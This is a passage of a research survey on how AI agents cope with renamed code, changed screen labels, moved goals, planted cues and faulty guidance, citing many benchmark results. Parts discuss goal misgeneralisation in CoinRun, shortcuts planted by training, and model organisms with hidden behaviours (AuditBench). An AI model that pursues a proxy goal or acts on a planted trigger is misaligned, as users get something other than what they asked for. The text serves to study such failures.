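Some studies of models without an agent's tools report much larger losses. *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) tested five small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to repair short Java programs. Each model had ten attempts per bug. Renaming one local variable, for example from `temp` to `count`, cut the success rate by more than half, in one case from 24.81% to 12.28%. Rabbi and Yang suggest that fine-tuning made the models rely on familiar names. That cannot be the whole explanation, because renaming a parameter changed the rate by less than 6%, even though the new names were chosen by the same method.

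*Consistent or Sensitive?* (Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli, 2026) tested five models on revising Java methods in response to a reviewer's comment. The researchers applied nine kinds of edit to the code, one at a time, and in the worst case a model lost 45.3% of the revisions it had got right before. Edits close to the lines under review did the most harm. Restructuring the code did more harm than adding dead code, but the dead code contained no words from the comment, so it was not a decoy in the sense used here. The scoring was strict, because a model failed if it made the requested change but also undid the researchers' edit. A coding agent that did the same could still pass its tests.

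*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller losses. Seven models lost between 4.0 and 16.0 percentage points on an old collection of Java bugs, and the three also tested on newer bugs showed no consistent loss there. On the old collection, the drop was largest for code that was most predictable to the open models, which again suggests memorization. Part of the drop is probably a statistical artefact, because De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had repaired at least once in the original code, and a lucky repair may not recur even when the code is unchanged.

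### Why the agents lost so little

The coding agents' success rates fell far less than those of the narrowly trained shop and household agents, some of which lost most of their successes when the names of actions or objects changed. None of these studies compares narrowly and broadly trained agents in the same rewritten repositories, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

Drăgoi considers feedback a likely reason, since a coding agent can read the code, run the tests and correct its mistakes. But feedback only helps an agent that has learned to act on it, and some shop agents ignored error messages that gave them the right word. Broad training may help with this, because a general model has seen many projects that use different names for the same idea, while the ALFWorld templates use only one name for each idea.

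The edits to the repositories may also have been milder, because the code that needed repair usually kept its name or was renamed in the issue as well. An agent could still find that code by searching for a word from the issue.

Because all of these edits preserve the goal, an agent that hardly needs the issue could also keep a steady score. This is a real possibility on public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues gave models the identifier of an issue and a few facts from it, then revealed more of the issue step by step, without showing them the repository. For more than 18% of the issues, each model produced details of the actual repair or its tests that were not in the prompt. An agent that remembers a repair could apply it regardless of the issue's content. To detect this, an experimenter could ask for a different change to the same function, such as sending 20 kg parcels by courier only on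 weekdays, and score the result with tests written for the new request.

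## Web and screen agents when labels and descriptions change

A coding agent can take a name from an issue and search the code for it. An agent that uses websites and apps also starts from words, such as "click Submit", but it has to turn them into a click on the right part of the screen. Researchers call this step *grounding*.

Some agents ground an instruction by choosing a point. In the notation of *GoClick* (2026), slightly simplified, a model *g* receives a screenshot *I* and a description *L* of the target, and returns coordinates *c*:

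*c* = *g*(*I*, *L*)

The click is correct if *c* falls inside the target's box. Other agents instead read a list of the page's buttons, links and text boxes, usually taken from its underlying code, and specify one for the software to click. The prompt in *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the example `button:has-text('Submit')`, which tells the browser to find a button containing the word "Submit".

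Instructions often identify a target by its on-screen label rather than its position ("the button at the top right"), appearance or function, and an agent can then often find it by matching words. Chen and Jacucci (2026) tested this in *Lexical Coupling in GUI Element Grounding*, using 32,646 recorded steps from Android apps. They ranked the elements on each screen with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that has no information about what words mean. BM25 ranked the correct element first in 55.7% of steps, compared with 2.2% for random ranking. Five language models that compare the meanings of texts scored lower than BM25, at 46.7 to 52.0%. When the target had no readable label, none of these methods exceeded 12.4%.

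An agent can therefore reach a success rate of 55.7% without understanding the task. Chen and Jacucci add that matching the label is often a valid way to find the target, since a user who says "Submit" usually wants the button marked "Submit". To test whether an agent can find the target any other way, an experimenter has to describe the target without its label or change the label.

### The same target, named or located

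Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) did the first of these in *GUI-Perturbed*. They took 390 steps from recorded tasks on real websites and wrote two instructions for each. One named the target by its text ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and the other gave its position relative to a landmark ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). Both instructions have the same target, so replacing one with the other is a goal-preserving edit.

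They also made four versions of each page: the original, one with new styles and shuffled buttons, one zoomed out to 70%, and one with smaller text. They tested three models with 7 billion parameters, all of which return coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL is a general model for images and text. UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL trained further on screen tasks, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for clicking inside the target. Each model answered every item with and without written reasoning.

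The table gives the percentage of correct clicks, averaged over the two reasoning settings. The figures for restyled pages and smaller text come from subtracting the published drops, so they may be off by 0.1.

| Model | Target described by | Original page | Restyled | 70% zoom | Smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | Name | 92.8 | 91.5 | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| GTA1 | Position | 65.8 | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
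| Qwen2.5-VL | Name | 86.9 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Position | 45.0 | 44.9 | 40.1 | 42.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Name | 91.0 | 88.6 | 84.9 | 91.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Position | 35.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 35.0 |

Describing the target by its position lowered the models' scores by 27 to 56 percentage points, while no change to the page lowered them by more than 8. The models are unlikely to have been ignoring the instructions, since they found around 90% of the targets that were named.

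Zooming out was the only change to the page that consistently lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where things usually appear at a fixed scale. But zooming to 70% also shrinks the target to about half its area (0.7² = 0.49), so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. Allowing a wider margin for error on the zoomed page would help separate these explanations.

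Restyling hardly changed the averages, but it changed whether the click was correct in 698 of 4,680 comparisons, with 378 getting worse and 320 getting better. The comparison is less controlled for positions than for names, because the published procedure picks the landmark after altering the page, so the instruction may also change if the buttons have moved.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make UI-TARS-1.5 more robust by training it on altered pages. None of the training sets helped on average, and 25,000 examples did more harm than 6,500. They adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so more extensive training might work better.

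### Label dependence or weak spatial reasoning?

A model could fail on "the button above 'Email'" because it finds targets by matching their text, which this instruction doesn't contain. It could also fail because the instruction requires more work, since the model has to find "Email", look above it and pick out a button. The same ambiguity arose with scrambled planning problems.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to weak spatial reasoning. When UI-TARS-1.5 wrote out its reasoning, its drop shrank from 63.3 points to 48.7, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in working out the spatial relation. But writing out its reasoning made GTA1 worse on both kinds of instruction.

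Some of their evidence suggests that models follow the label instead. Asked to click the "First Name" text box, one model clicked the words "First Name" above the box. This is literal anchoring, although on many websites clicking a label also puts the cursor in its box, so the mistake might do no harm. UI-TARS-1.5, which was trained on 18.4 million screen elements, found named targets more often than Qwen2.5-VL but scored 10 points lower on targets identified by position. That training may have strengthened the habit of looking for matching text. GTA1's much better score on positions shows that later training can undo at least some of the damage.

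Two controls would separate the explanations. The first removes the label from the instruction without adding spatial reasoning, for example by asking for "the button that sends the form". A model that fails here but succeeds with "Submit" depends on the label. The second keeps the screenshot and the landmark but changes the relation, so that "left of Save" becomes "right of Save". Neither instruction names the target, so the model can't find it by matching its label.

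Jahin and Parvez (2026) built the second control in *GUI-Primitives*, with 497 such pairs covering seven relations, including left and right, above and below, and inside and outside. Each pair is a small contrast set, so a model that always clicks the most prominent element cannot get both right. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 19 models, clicking the correct element about 32% of the time. In a separate check, people who only had to choose between the two possible targets were right 96.9% of the time.

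But most of the models' errors were clicks that missed both possible targets, not confusions between left and right. These misses made up 60 to 92% of clicks, depending on the model. Clicks that landed on one of the two targets hit the correct one 82 to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and first and second in a list. For "inside" and for elements partly covered by others, accuracy was close to chance. These percentages may overstate how well the models tell the targets apart, since the screens on which they hit either target were probably the easier ones.

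Jahin and Parvez then marked the two possible targets on the screenshot and asked the model to choose one. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, so it could interpret most of the relations but had trouble locating the elements. A smaller model, OS-Atlas, rose from 10% to 52%, which is no better than chance. Poor localisation is therefore a third possible cause of low accuracy with positional instructions.

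Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a paraphrase test in *BiGrounder* that comes closer to the first control. They gave models four equivalent wordings for each of 564 screen elements. The share of elements that Qwen3-VL-4B found with at least one wording was 17.4 points higher than the share it found with all four. The gap was 14.8 points for BiGrounder, a version trained on rewordings that it generated itself. The average loss from any single rewording cannot exceed this gap, so rewording lowered accuracy less here than positional instructions did in *GUI-Perturbed*. However, the models and screens were different, and a reworded instruction can still contain the word on the button. To divide the 27 to 56 points between the possible causes, researchers would need to run both controls on the same models and pages.

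### When a single click no longer works

Bai and colleagues changed what a click does but kept the user's request and the labels the same, which is the reverse of renaming a tool's actions. They generated ten working websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, with 149 tasks. In two of the test conditions, some buttons and links that normally respond to a single click needed a double click. The page stated the new rule in one condition and only hinted at it in the other, where a single click visibly selected the item without opening it.

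The table shows the average percentage of checkpoints passed across all eight models. A checkpoint is an intermediate or final stage of a task, such as reaching the right page.

| Model | Normal clicks | Double click, rule stated | Double click, rule not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 39.4 | 28.9 |
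| o4-mini | 61.4 | 38.3 | 33.7 |
| Average of eight models | 53.9 | 31.3 | 26.2 |
| Computer science graduate students | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the stated rule, the models lost an average of 27.7 points. Stating the rule recovered only 5.1 of those points on average, with gains ranging from 0.3 points for GLM-4.6V to about 10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People needed less than one extra step on average in either version.

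Most of the loss remained when the page stated the rule, so difficulty discovering the rule does not explain most of it. Agents either overlooked the stated rule or did not act on it. Whether or not the page stated the rule, about 96% of runs contained the same action twice or more in a row, compared with 58% under normal conditions, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. In another condition, actions failed at random 35% of the time, and the models still passed 46.1% of checkpoints. Retrying works when a click fails by chance, but not when the page requires a different kind of click.

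This resembles the behavior of the tool-using agents that kept calling "click" after an error message told them to use "press". But a single click is a habit of action, not a word, so the result is only indirect evidence of literal anchoring. It is also unclear whether the agents had a double-click action, because the published prompt abbreviates its list of available actions and the examples it prints do not include one. If the agents had to combine two separate clicks, the delay between them could have made the agents fail even after they understood the rule.

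### Coordinates, page elements and visual noise

An agent that chooses page elements by their text might seem more likely to depend on labels than one that chooses coordinates. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds in *RealGUINoise*, though to answer a different question. They ran seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without common disturbances such as pop-ups, slow loading and misleading banners. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table gives the relative drop in tasks passed under visual noise, which includes cookie banners, blurring, and changes in font size and colour.

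| Agent | Tasks | What it chooses | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Web | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Web | Page elements | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Web | Page elements | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Phone | Page elements | 62.5% |
| OpenManus | Web | Tool calls | 6.2% |

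All three agents that chose coordinates lost less than any of those that chose elements. One possible reason is that a page's code can still list a button that a banner covers, so an agent that chooses elements tries to click something it cannot reach. But the agents also differ in how they plan, what they observe and how they recover from mistakes, and Claude Computer Use runs on a different language model from the other six. Wu and colleagues therefore call the pattern exploratory. The phone results also rest on only 35 tasks, of which each phone agent passed just 14 without noise. The drops of 62.5% and 12.5% could mean five tasks lost out of eight and one out of eight.

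Even a reliable difference of this kind would reveal little about literal anchoring, because most visual noise leaves the words on the buttons unchanged. Suppose the user asks for "Submit" and a cookie banner covers the button. An agent that understands the request and an agent that only looks for the word "Submit" both have to close the banner first. If one of them fails, the banner may be the whole reason, and if both succeed, the second has still done so by finding the word. If the button instead reads "Send" and the rest of the page stays the same, only the second agent loses its cue.

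One of the visual disturbances does change the labels, by translating the page into another language. The published drops in performance average its effect with those of banners and blurred text, so they do not show how each kind of agent copes with translation. Agents that choose coordinates can still depend on labels. The three models in *GUI-Perturbed* all chose coordinates, and they did much worse when the instruction left out the target's name.

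## Useless keys, moved coins and planted cues

A web agent can do well by always looking for the word "Submit", because that word nearly always marks the button the user wants. Its success therefore doesn't show whether it is pursuing the goal or the word. The same problem arises with any cue that reliably accompanies the goal, including a place or an object. To find out whether an agent pursues the goal or the cue, an experimenter can move the goal away from its usual place, or keep the cue in a task where it has no use. The experimenter can also plant a cue in the training data, and so know in advance which shortcut was available.

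### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent received no written instruction. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward alone defined the goal. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

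For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that in new surroundings an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

Let *R* be the reward for touching the coin and *R′* an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, the best way to play is the same for both, so training cannot favour an agent that pursues *R* over one that pursues *R′*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". A tester can distinguish the agents only on a level where the two rewards require different moves.

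An agent that got lost would also miss the coin. To distinguish getting lost from pursuing the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for a particular square, or it was following a fixed rule that picks each move based on what is directly ahead. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 for the first explanation on paths they had constructed to lead to the goal's old position, and 0.07 on paths that mostly wandered at random. The method needs a list of every goal the agent might have, which makes it impractical in larger environments.

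A success rate can overstate how well a misgeneralising agent has learned the goal, because the agent may reach it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead came from its skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have influenced it a little.

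The agent may also have learned to head for the end wall, where the coin had always been, rather than simply to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so someone looking only at those estimates would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

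When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, reports that it was enough to spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level. But in a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its position.

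It is hard to predict which feature associated with the goal in training an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that 12 agents, each trained to reach a single coloured shape, tended to favour shape over colour. It also reports that agents trained on one object and then another often kept a preference for features of the first.

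In the last of the 2021 experiments, an agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

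### A key without a door

Language models can show a milder attraction to keys without any such training in the experiment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on text grids where A marks the agent, G the goal and # a wall. The model sees the whole grid and is told to reach G in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

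The researchers first changed the layout without making the task harder. They reflected each of 300 grids, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these edits had a statistically significant effect on the share of runs that reached the goal or the share of moves that were optimal. An agent that had learned to move right, like the one in CoinRun, would have failed on many of these grids.

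They then added a key, marked K. In one set of grids, the agent needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal. In another, there was no door. A third set had two equally short paths to the goal with a key on one of them, and the researchers compared these grids with the same grids without a key. The table gives percentages from about 100 runs per setting.

| Setting | Runs that reached the goal | Optimal moves | Runs that picked up the key |
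|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 100.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Key, no door | 98.9 | 97.2 | 17.0 |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4 | 76.0 | 67.3 |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5 | 74.3 | – |

In the grids without a door, 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because its training text describes many games in which keys matter.

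Their prompt may explain the detours more simply. It describes K as a key that can unlock doors and says "You must pick up the key before you can open the door". After reading this, a model might well act as if there were a door, although the grid shows none. It also could do little reasoning to check, because the researchers set its reasoning effort to "low" after finding that it would not finish reasoning on the large, dense grids. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could delete the paragraph about doors, and in another version call the object a stone. If the detours stopped only when the object was called a stone, the word "key" would be responsible.

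Some of the figures for the key are stronger evidence than others. The 75% is a share of only the wrong moves, which were about 3% of all moves, and some of those would lead towards the key by chance. On the grids with two paths, an agent without a preference should pick up the key about half the time, so 67.3% probably reflects a real attraction. A better comparison would be how often the agent took the same path when the key was absent. Taking that path is not a mistake, because both paths are equally short. The difference between 71.4% and 75.5% is about four runs in a hundred and could easily be chance. The share of optimal moves was also slightly higher with the key than without it.

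The lack of a significant difference for the rotated and reflected grids does not show that these changes had no effect. To show that any effect was negligible, the researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, such as three percentage points, and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. The published effect sizes are small, at most about 0.11, so a large effect is unlikely. But these are averages over many grids, and some grids could have become easier for the model while others became harder, as happened when web pages were restyled.

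The four edits also don't change the letters or the instruction, so an agent that depends on the letter G would pass, as would one that ignores the instruction and always goes to G. Asking the agent to go to the key or a numbered square would test whether it follows the request. Any result would apply only to one fairly small model, but the pattern may be wider. *No More, No Less* (2026) reports that agents working from a command line often act on irrelevant distractors while still completing their main task. A success rate, such as the 98.9% in the grids without a door, doesn't measure these detours.

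### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, the kind of classifier used on the robots' internal activity, to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activity. The probes classified each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network probe got about 70% of squares right, while a linear probe got at most 39.1%.

The probe found the real goal square in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it also labelled many neighbouring squares as the goal. Figures in Arghal and colleagues' conference slides imply that only about 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal on the largest grids were correct. The model's activity therefore contains the goal's approximate position, but, as with the robots, this may be only a trace of what the model has just read.

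The probe can also show whether the agent's mistakes would be correct moves on the reconstructed map. For example, if that map puts the goal two squares too far left, a move to the left may be wrong on the real grid but right on the map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's non-optimal moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

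The distinction is useful, but 57.9% is hard to judge without a comparison. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead towards any given square, so a map with the goal in a random place would also "explain" many mistakes. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed map, so the real grid accounts for the moves better. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raises the 82.5% figure, but this would happen with almost any map, because more moves then count as optimal.

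*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an account in which a goal causes the behaviour associated with having it, and a probe cannot establish causes. Arghal and colleagues also made pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers together always changed it, but doing this for the whole grid is close to showing the model the other grid.

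The probes therefore give some reason to think that the model's errors come from an imprecise internal map of the grid, but they don't identify a goal that drives its actions. They also don't explain the model's detours for the key, because Arghal and colleagues trained the probes on grids without keys.

### Tags that trigger a search

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-OSS-20B learned about keys. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Spurious Tool Use* by planting an association themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer.

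In each training run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the questions of one kind. Three cues suggested searching: a made-up source label (WEB_INDEX_742), the tag REFERENCE, and a request to put the final answer between "answer" tags. Three others suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the tag CODE. Yang and colleagues attached the search cues to factual questions and the programming cues to maths problems. They then gave the trained agent the other kind of question, with and without the cue, and measured

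Δ = (share of tool calls with the cue) − (share of tool calls without it)

The question is the same in both versions, so any reliable difference comes from the cue. The table gives the search rate on maths problems, in per cent. DeepMath is the collection used in training, and GSM8K contains easier school problems. In the last row, the agent had not seen the source label before the test.

| Cue on factual questions in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
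|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| REFERENCE | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| "Answer" tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| None (source label in the test only) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The source label raised the search rate on school maths by 39.2 percentage points. Before training, the model almost never searched on these problems, with or without the label, so it must have learned to associate the label with searching during the experiment.

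The programming cues had no clear effect on factual questions. Yang and colleagues note that during training the agent improved on factual questions, from about 45% to 75% correct, but hardly improved at maths. They suggest that an agent comes to associate a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The cue's meaning also seems to matter, because programming cues added to the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. Both conclusions rest on two kinds of task and a single training run per condition.

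In another series of experiments, Yang and colleagues weakened the link between the "answer" tags and the factual questions. When 80% of the training questions with the tags were factual, the tags still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, the effect vanished. The agent kept the shortcut even when a fifth of the tagged examples contradicted it, whereas in CoinRun, misplacing the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference. This is possibly because an agent that runs past the coin loses its reward, while one that makes a pointless search can still answer correctly and receive the full reward.

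Yang and colleagues then had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. The search rate on maths problems with the cue fell to 0.3% or less. But an agent that had stopped searching altogether would also score perfectly on this measure. The published results for the new reward cover only maths, so the same agent still needs to be tested on factual questions to show that it searches when it should.

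### Using a planted shortcut to check a detection method

When a detection method identifies a word that a model relies on, the result is usually impossible to check, because nobody knows what the model really relies on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a program that rates film reviews. Four common settings of methods that score each word's importance disagreed about the word "eastwood". One ranked it highest, two lowest and one in the middle. Asking people which words matter would not settle the question, since they would point to the words that *should* decide the rating. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, planting a shortcut lets researchers know what the model uses.

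Bastings and colleagues insert made-up words into some of the training reviews, so that these words alone determine the label. For example, the label may depend on which of two such words comes first. They train one model on this data and another on the original data, then test both on reviews in which only the planted words reveal the answer. The first model got at least 99.7% right and the second 50%, which is chance. So the first model must be using the planted words, and a good detection method should rank them at the top. If there are *k* planted words, the method's score on a review is

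precision = (planted words among its top *k*) / *k*

A method scores 0.5 if its top two words include only one of the two planted words. Some popular methods did poorly on this test, but one that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well on one type of model.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues allows a similar check of whether comparing search rates with and without a search cue can detect the shortcut. On maths problems, the difference was between 7.7 and 39.2 points for agents trained with the cue, and between −0.3 and 1.8 points for agents trained without it. The ranges do not overlap, so the method works here. Comparing final-answer accuracy would have missed the source label, which lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on DeepMath and 1.4 on GSM8K, no more than the changes in agents trained without the label.

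A method that passes such a check may still fail on shortcuts that nobody planted, because the tester in this example knows which tag to try, while a real shortcut could be any feature of the prompt. How researchers plant the behaviour also matters. In *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, an automated investigator found the behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations.

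Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe two models that each showed a planted behaviour in about 71% of cases, although one had begun to repeat itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models with planted behaviours, one tool for reading internal activity worked better the more general knowledge the model had kept, so a test on damaged models would have underrated the tool. Wang, Bau and Wallace also recommend measuring how often the behaviour appears without its trigger. Otherwise, a model that searched the web for every question would seem to have learned to respond to the tag.

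## Agents given instructions that the environment contradicts

A planted tag misleads an agent only because training has made responding to it a habit, whereas written guidance that is partly wrong or out of date can mislead any agent that trusts it. A demanding test of whether an agent follows its goal therefore keeps the goal clear and reachable, makes part of the guidance false, and gives the agent a way to discover this. The guidance can use ordinary words, which avoids failures caused by unfamiliar names.

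### Directions along a closed road

Suppose an agent has to reach a bakery. It faces north, and its directions are to go forward three tiles, turn left and go forward two more. After one tile, it sees a barrier across the road ahead and a side road on the left. The side road runs two tiles west, then two tiles north to the bakery.

An agent that follows the goal can work out from the directions that the bakery is three tiles north and two tiles west of the start. After going one tile north, it still needs to go two north and two west, which it can do by taking the side road. An agent that only carries out the list tries to go forward twice more, stays where it is, turns left and goes forward two tiles. After attempting every step, it is two tiles south of the bakery.

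False directions cannot hurt an agent that ignores directions and wanders until it sees the bakery. An experimenter therefore also has to run the agent with no directions and with correct ones, which should help an agent that reads them.

### MIRAGE

Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built closed roads into a benchmark called MIRAGE, described in *Beyond Blind Following*. In the navigation tasks, the agent crosses a map of 12 by 12 tiles and sees only the nine tiles around it. In the cooking tasks, it collects ingredients from a shop, a farm and several harbours and prepares dishes. In the game tasks, it gathers materials on several levels, crafts a weapon and fights a boss. A further 450 tasks use simulated websites.

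The guidance can have four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | The recipe does not mention where to find the ingredients |
| Incorrect | The directions give the wrong number of tiles, or a weapon recipe has a wrong component |
| Underspecified | The agent gets a list of materials without their locations |
| Misaligned | The guidance was right, but a road has closed or an item has a new name |

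Only incorrect and misaligned guidance conflicts with the environment, while the other two kinds leave the agent with less information. The tasks remain solvable, and the agent can discover the faults, for example by using a game command that lists the valid weapon recipes at any time.

The table gives success rates in per cent for five models, each of which attempted 100 tasks once per condition. All five are small or older by the standards of late 2026.

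| Guidance | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: correct tile counts | 100 | 94 | 99 | 90 | 97 |
| Navigation: wrong tile counts | 68 | 38 | 20 | 13 | 34 |
| Navigation: correct tile counts, then a road closes | 82 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Navigation: none | 30 | 32 | 10 | 1 | 32 |
| Game: correct | 70 | 46 | 45 | 44 | 69 |
| Game: invalid recipe | 12 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 26 |
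| Game: items renamed | 34 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 45 |
| Game: none | 16 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

All five models did far better with correct directions than with none, so they were using the directions. When a road closed, the success rates of four models fell by more than four fifths. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B did worse with outdated directions than with no directions at all. But the runs without directions used maps with open roads, so the closure itself may have caused part of this difference. A fairer baseline would be the closed map without directions.

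In one failed run, an agent prioritized the guidance over the goal. The guidance was to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn was not ripe. The agent went to the shop and saw corn in stock, but reasoned that it should not buy any because the guidance specified the farm. It went back to cook without corn.

The renamed items come closest to a test of literal anchoring. The guidance mentions "Fire Essence", but the game calls the same item "Fire Residue", and a character or a book in the game explains the difference. Success fell by 18 to 36 percentage points. Some of the loss may come from poor exploration, because the agent has to find the explanation first. In the harmless renaming of tools, the description stayed in the prompt. On the simulated websites, GPT-4o's success on Reddit tasks fell from 86.7% to 56.2% when link names in the guidance differed slightly from those on the page, as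 with "Orders" and "All Orders".

People coped better. Five participants reached the destination in 96% of attempts with correct directions, 72% with incorrect ones and 78% when the environment had changed. In the game, they did better after a change (78%) than with correct guidance (61%), which Fu and colleagues attribute to people becoming more attentive. But the game percentages are consistent with as few as 18 attempts per condition, and the difference would then be three attempts.

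Warning the agent about faulty guidance, with an example of how to recover, had mixed effects. It raised success from 48% to 60% in cooking tasks where stored ingredients went missing. On closed roads, success fell from 8% to 6%, so doubting the guidance was not enough to help the agent find a detour. Tests that use only faulty guidance would miss the harm the warning did when guidance was correct. In cooking tasks with correct guidance, success fell from 65% to 58% because the agent began to doubt it.

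### AgentPerturb

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on professional work. It altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes and conversation carried over from earlier work, or the tool descriptions. Each alteration removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or made something incorrect. It applied all twelve combinations to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks: APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon, which has long tasks in ordinary software.

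Only the relative losses are comparable between the two benchmarks, because APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon counts only complete successes.

| Model | APEX-Agents: original | Altered | Relative loss | Toolathlon: original | Altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
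| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of the ten models on the original APEX-Agents tasks and the largest relative loss. The original scores rest on one attempt at each of 25 tasks, so a few lucky runs could exaggerate a model's loss. Luck is unlikely to explain a 41-point drop, but it could easily explain Kimi-K3's one-point drop.

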